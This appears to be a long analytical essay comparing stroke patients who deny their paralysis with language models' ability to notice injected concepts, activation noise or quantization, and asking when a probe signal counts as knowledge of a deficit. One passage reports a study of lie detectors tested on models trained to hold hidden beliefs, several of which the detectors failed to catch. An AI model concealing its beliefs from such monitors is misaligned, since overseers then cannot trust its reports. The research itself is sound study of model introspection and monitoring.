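Some models sometimes report a change to their internal state when the change is brief and corresponds to a concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation steers it towards the concept of dust.

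Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition ensured that the model could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

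The success rate depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, and its answer hinted at the concept in 2 of 50 injected trials. This question is much closer to Izawa and colleagues' question about modifications. Opus 4.1 also found random changes without a meaning harder to notice. It reported 9 out of 100 of these changes, and only when they were stronger than the concepts that worked best.

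One of the failures resembles a patient's denial. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly affected the reply, but that does not mean the model had registered the injection, since steering towards "ocean" makes the word more likely anyway.

### Do the reports hold up?

Two later studies found similar effects in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two models much larger than those Izawa and colleagues had used. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose authors include Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B responsible for the reports.

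| Study | Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
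| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The control groups were small, and zero false reports in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 10%. A bias towards answering yes is a bigger concern. At many layers, Lederman and Mahowald's injections made Qwen say that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said this of itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the bias does not explain the whole effect at that layer.

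The models were also poor at naming what had changed. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is.

Singh and colleagues question even the claim that models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too. When the researchers offered "a change to the prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell prompt changes from injections.

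This is a good objection to saying that the models inspect their own activations, but it matters less for awareness of damage. A patient who said only "something is wrong with me" would be more aware than one who insisted that nothing was. Izawa and colleagues' models did not consistently produce even this general report.

### A default "no"

A model's denial may also reflect a tendency to answer "no". Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which their models denied an injection and estimated the odds of "yes" against "no" from the middle layers. These odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but they fell again in the last layers. On other questions whose correct answer was "no", injections lowered the odds.

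*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the default to features in Gemma's later layers that promote the answer "No". Features in earlier layers respond to an injection by suppressing these "No" features. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests increased both detection and false reports, as the table shows.

The signal detection model used for blindsight can explain both changes without any improvement in the signal. A 63.8% rate of correct reports and a 7.3% rate of false ones correspond to averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the signal stays the same and the threshold rises until Gemma reports only 10.8% of injections, it should make a false report about once in 850 trials, which is close enough to zero. So the unmodified Gemma may have the same signal but a very high threshold for reporting it, as the patient GY did.

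Izawa and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-27B, so researchers could remove the same direction from its quantized versions and ask them about damage again. If the most impaired versions then reported a problem more often than the intact one, caution would explain some of their earlier failures to report damage.

A direct question is unreliable because caution can produce a false "no" and a bias towards "yes" can produce a false "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained Llama-3.1-8B's apparent success at detecting injections. But when the same model had to pick which of ten sentences had received an injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. As with blindsight, a forced choice revealed information that the yes-or-no question had missed.

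In other experiments, interventions left a detectable signal inside models, but the models' reports rarely reflected it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes eight open models whose reports did not distinguish a real intervention from a sham one, although probes could detect the intervention in both models whose activations the study examined. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain state" changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected where the model formed its answer. The model reported the state more often than in control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points, although it could be trained to name the state without error. This is close to the pattern in patients such as CB, except that researchers added a state to the model, whereas the patients had lost an ability.

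### Why noise may be easier to notice than quantization

The best evidence that models can notice something like damage comes from Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disrupted the activations for one sentence of a prompt, either by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or by adding small random numbers (noise). Neither change has a meaning that could bias the model toward saying a particular word.

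All eight open models could identify which of two sentences the researchers had disrupted, with about 80% accuracy or better once the disruption was strong enough. When given a single sentence and asked whether anything had happened to it, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time without a disruption. At the highest strengths, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The disruption did not have the same effect on answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result. The models could still answer easy questions about the sentences, which suggests that they detected the disruption before it impaired them much.

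Quantization also adds small errors, but to every token. In Fornasiere and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the prompt passed through the model normally and could serve as a comparison. A quantized model has no undamaged sentence for comparison. The text experiments also suggest that comparison matters, since models could pick out a 4-bit answer beside better ones but not on its own.

Training may be able to supply what is missing. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise the normal pattern of its activations so that it could recognise any departure from it. The results in *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) are somewhat encouraging. Its best model, trained to report injected concepts, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training, with no false reports. Izawa and colleagues trained their models on only one or two quantization methods, which may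 be too few for the models to learn what the methods have in common.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention quantization as a change they have not yet tried. Researchers could process one sentence of a prompt with quantized weights and the rest with the original ones. If a model could identify that sentence but reported nothing wrong when the whole prompt was processed with quantized weights, the lack of anything to compare against would explain its failure better than an inability to sense the damage.

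## When does a hidden signal count as knowledge of a deficit?

A probe can tell a quantized model from the original almost perfectly, and a tape measure can show that CB reached further along the tray than most other deniers. Whether the model or the patient knows about the damage depends on what knowledge of a deficit requires. Four tests help to separate the possibilities:

- **Information:** something in the system varies with the deficit.
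- **Use:** the system itself relies on this information.
- **Own deficit:** the information is about what the system cannot do, and not just about how hard the task is.
- **Unavailability:** the system cannot report the information, as opposed to hiding it or never having had to answer a question about it.

A patient who freely admits the paralysis passes the tests of information, use and own deficit, so only the unavailability test distinguishes covert knowledge from open knowledge. Passing all four tests would not show that a model is conscious, or that a patient's implicit awareness is conscious.

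### Why each test is needed

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation in this way. The usual measure is mutual information, or how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's average error on new inputs puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property. A successful probe is therefore enough to show that the activations pass the information test.

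But this test is too easy to pass. A paralysed arm would pass it, because the arm is part of the patient and its failure to move carries plenty of information about the paralysis.

The use test excludes the arm. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printer's, but someone who navigates with it uses only the information about the streets. Someone who mops up spilled milk with it uses neither. In Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information that the system can exploit, if exploiting it makes possible robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and if the state helps to cause that behaviour.

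A state could meet these conditions and still represent only the task. A beginner and a champion may both hesitate over the same chess position because it is hard, so hesitation alone doesn't show what the beginner lacks. To apply the own-deficit test, researchers should keep the task the same and change the ability. The signal should then change if it represents a deficit, but not if it represents only the task's difficulty. Researchers can change a model's ability by damaging it, but with a stroke patient they have to wait for a recovery.

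Finally, people who have never mentioned their shoe size still know it, and so do people who lie about it, but neither group has covert knowledge. The first possibility is easy to exclude by asking, preferably in more than one way. Lying is harder to exclude, but a bet can help. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when someone chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, the choice reveals which they think is more likely.

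Ramachandran's prizes worked in much the same way. His patients were probably sincere, because pretending not to know about the paralysis would have meant giving up the smaller prize, which they could easily have won. Other patients may differ. Langer and Bogousslavsky list partial awareness, denial, coping and nonconscious processing as possible reasons for a mismatch between what patients say and what they do. Of these, only nonconscious processing clearly passes the unavailability test.

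Herrmann and Levinstein note that bets don't work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Lie detectors are not yet a good substitute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four of them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, partly because Cooney's checks favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. A gap between a probe and a model's answer therefore does not show whether the model is withholding something or cannot report it.

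### How the evidence does on the tests

| Evidence | Information | Use | Own deficit | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp near the centre of an object | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Slowed responses to sentences about paralysis | Probably | Weak | Unclear | Probably |
| Guesses in blindsight | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Correctness probes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |
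| Abstention by language models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trace of quantization | Yes | Not shown | No | Yes, before training |

In the grasping task, whatever moved the patients' hands towards the centre was clearly in use. It was probably information about the arm, but the samples are small and CB's own result was not significant. Whether it concerned the deficit depends on whether a motor habit could have the same effect. The patients probably could not report it, since Moro and colleagues asked them about each object just before the lift. However, a patient with a faint doubt might still have answered "two".

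Sentences about paralysis slowed the deniers' responses more than other unpleasant sentences did, so the deniers had probably registered something about the topic. Their use of this information was weak, because a delay does not help a patient do anything. It is unclear whether the information concerned their own deficit, because arguments with hospital staff could also explain the delay. The deniers said that the sentences did not apply to them, but they said this on a different occasion, so the information was only probably unavailable to them.

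GY, a patient with blindsight, made guesses about a circle or a patch of colour, but he described his blindness freely. Phillips and his critics disagree about whether he could have reported more about the targets.

*Correctness probes.* Steering changed Gemma's stated confidence at some of the points where a probe could detect whether its answer was correct, but not at others. Question difficulty explains much of what probes detect, but probably not all of it. Stated confidence contains some of the same information, and retraining can make it contain more.

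*Abstention.* A model may abstain because a question is hard for anyone, so this evidence also only partly passes the own-deficit test. The confidence ratings of Kumaran's models already contained much of the information that predicted abstention, and only the remainder could be covert knowledge.

In the quantization case, the trace identified the version of the model even when that version had lost almost no ability, so it fails the own-deficit test. No untrained model clearly used the trace. The models could not report it reliably until Izawa and colleagues trained them to, and then they could do so only for the methods used in training.

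### Could a hand adjust without any knowledge of the arm?

A sceptic can explain the patients' grasp without assuming that the brain represents the paralysis. According to Esposito and colleagues, these patients "neither perceive nor record their paralysis", yet often adjust their performance over time without knowing it.

A motor system could have moved CB's hand towards the centre of the tray by keeping track of only the wrist and the tray, not the left arm. A tray held in one hand twists the wrist with a force equal to the tray's weight multiplied by the distance from the hand to the tray's centre. If the load is even, a hand at the edge of a 46 cm tray is 23 cm from the centre. CB's average grip was about 7.5 cm from it, which reduces the twist by about two-thirds. A system that adjusted the hand's position after each lift to reduce the twist would end up in much the same place.

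Other signs of implicit awareness have similar explanations. Bottini and colleagues quote Bisiach and Geminiani's remark that patients who deny their paralysis usually do not object to being confined to bed. This could be a sign of awareness, but most hospital patients stay in bed when told to.

The best reply is that when a patient reaches for the centre of the tray before lifting it, the motor system may be predicting that one hand will bear the load. Reaching there would not make sense if the left hand were going to lift the other end, because there would be little twist to avoid. If this prediction reliably guided the patient's hand, it could meet Yetman's conditions for a representation.

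But a habit does not require a prediction that the load will rest on one hand. Yetman distinguishes representations from reflexes and from continuous adjustment to feedback, and robustness is a practical way to tell them apart. A habit learned from trays might not extend to a basin or a saucepan, whereas a prediction about the left hand should affect how the patient handles any object that takes two hands. CB exceeded the cut-off on only two of the five objects, which is not very robust. Even if the prediction exists, "this load will rest on one hand" is much narrower than "my left arm is paralysed".

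A cruder sceptical explanation is that the patients are just confused, so their words and actions are bound to conflict. Double dissociations count against this, because general confusion should not produce such specific errors. Bottini and colleagues point out that AHP can occur without neglect and neglect without AHP. Some patients know that an arm has lost feeling but not that it is paralysed, and a few deny that an arm is theirs while recognising that they can't move it.

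These dissociations suggest that the brain monitors different problems separately, so information could reach one process and not another. But most of them are between what patients say about one problem and what they say about another, while hidden knowledge requires a dissociation between saying and doing. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues found a double dissociation of that kind, but measurement error could explain it.

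### A probe and an unreliable uncle

For language models, the sceptic's strongest argument is that the knowledge belongs to the researcher who trained the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), with a forecaster who predicts stock prices using only advice from an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are not what he believes.

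Suppose that stocks rise half the time and the uncle is wrong 80% of the time. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a stock will rise, and about 0.72 bits remain after hearing his advice. The mutual information between his advice and the outcome is therefore 0.28 bits, the same as for an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The uncle differs from the good adviser in what he does, since he keeps buying the wrong stocks.

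A probe is like the forecaster. The model has no access to the probe's weights, which turn the model's activations into good predictions, and it may not do anything similar itself.

The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B to separate true statements from false ones, following the method of Azaria and Mitchell. The probes correctly classified about 81% to 83% of scientific facts, a subject they had not been trained on, but only 37% to 41% of negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". New probes trained also on the original facts and on negated statements about companies still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

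Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fitted the training data, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online. *Truth-value judgment in language models*, a 2024 paper on how context affects such probes, acknowledges that a model's beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones. The sentence task has the same problem with patients, since a denier could have registered the doctors' opinion rather than the deficit itself.

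Researchers can answer the argument about the uncle by changing the activations. Harding proposes removing the information about a property from the activations while leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using that information. This is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties, and nobody knows exactly how the later layers use them. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce how well every plausible probe can detect the property, not just the probe that the researchers trained.

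Steering is a less strict test, but it has produced large effects. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5% of questions under maximum steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under maximum steering towards high confidence. Steering should not have had this effect if the information existed only in the researchers' analysis.

The way the researchers found the steering direction weakens this result. They compared trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The direction therefore includes the model's leaning towards abstaining, and steering along it may change the choice without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 is better in this respect, because its directions came from stated confidence and token probability.

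Evidence that a model uses a signal is stronger if altering the signal changes the model's behaviour in several ways that fit what the signal is supposed to represent. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper. Similarly, steering a model towards "this answer is probably wrong" should make it recheck a calculation or look up a fact, as well as choose an option marked "abstain".

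### Does knowledge require reasoning or report?

A system can represent something that it does not report. Yetman says that representations need not be conscious or open to introspection, and gives cognitive maps and the brain's analysis of grammar as typical cases. Harding's account covers only representations in parts of a system, not the attitudes of a whole person. Both accounts leave open whether such representations amount to belief or knowledge.

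Belief is more demanding. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for sentences that mean the same, and works for logical combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
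- **Use:** the model relies on it as one would rely on a belief.

The list doesn't include being able to report the belief. But coherence nearly requires that the information be available to reasoning. A belief that the left arm is paralysed should combine with the knowledge that tying a knot takes two hands, and lead to the conclusion "I can't tie a knot".

This did not happen in CF, one of the three best candidates for implicit awareness. CF understood what paralysis prevented another patient from doing, so the only thing missing was the fact that CF's own arm was paralysed. Whatever moved CF's hand towards the centre of an object was evidently not available for this inference. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, it was not much like a belief, although it could still have been a representation that guided the hand.

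The evidence on models is more mixed. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four requirements to representations of truth. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, but training the probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across topics. The study supports the view that models can have something like beliefs about the world, but it doesn't show that they have beliefs about their own mistakes. Correctness probes often fail when the topic changes, which is evidence against uniformity.

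That lack of uniformity matters less than a lack of use would. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement that makes a representation easier for researchers to work with. A model could track its errors in mathematics and in history by separate means and still make good use of both.

Covert knowledge therefore does not need to be belief. CF may have registered something about the load or the arm, but the evidence does not establish that CF secretly believes the arm is paralysed. Similarly, a probe result alone does not establish that a model knows it is wrong.

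### Where patients and models differ

When CB reaches for the middle of a tray, he is plainly using some information, and researchers have to work out what it is. With a language model, they can measure the information directly, but they then have to show that the model uses it.

Deniers also pass the unavailability test more convincingly than models do. Many keep denying the paralysis despite repeated questions, demonstrations and failed attempts to move, whereas a model's failure to report a doubt may depend on the wording of one question. Retraining a model to report the doubt does not prove that the report was available all along, because the retraining may have created the ability to make it. But it does show that the obstacle is often easy to remove, while deniers who admit the paralysis after criticism or stimulation usually lose that awareness again.

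The largest difference is that a paralysis affects everything the patient does with that arm, whereas most of the evidence from models concerns single answers. Quantization is the exception because it changes the whole model, but the trace it leaves does not correspond to how much ability the model has lost. The closest equivalent to CB would be a damaged model that abstained more often on the questions it could no longer answer, while claiming to be as good at them as before.
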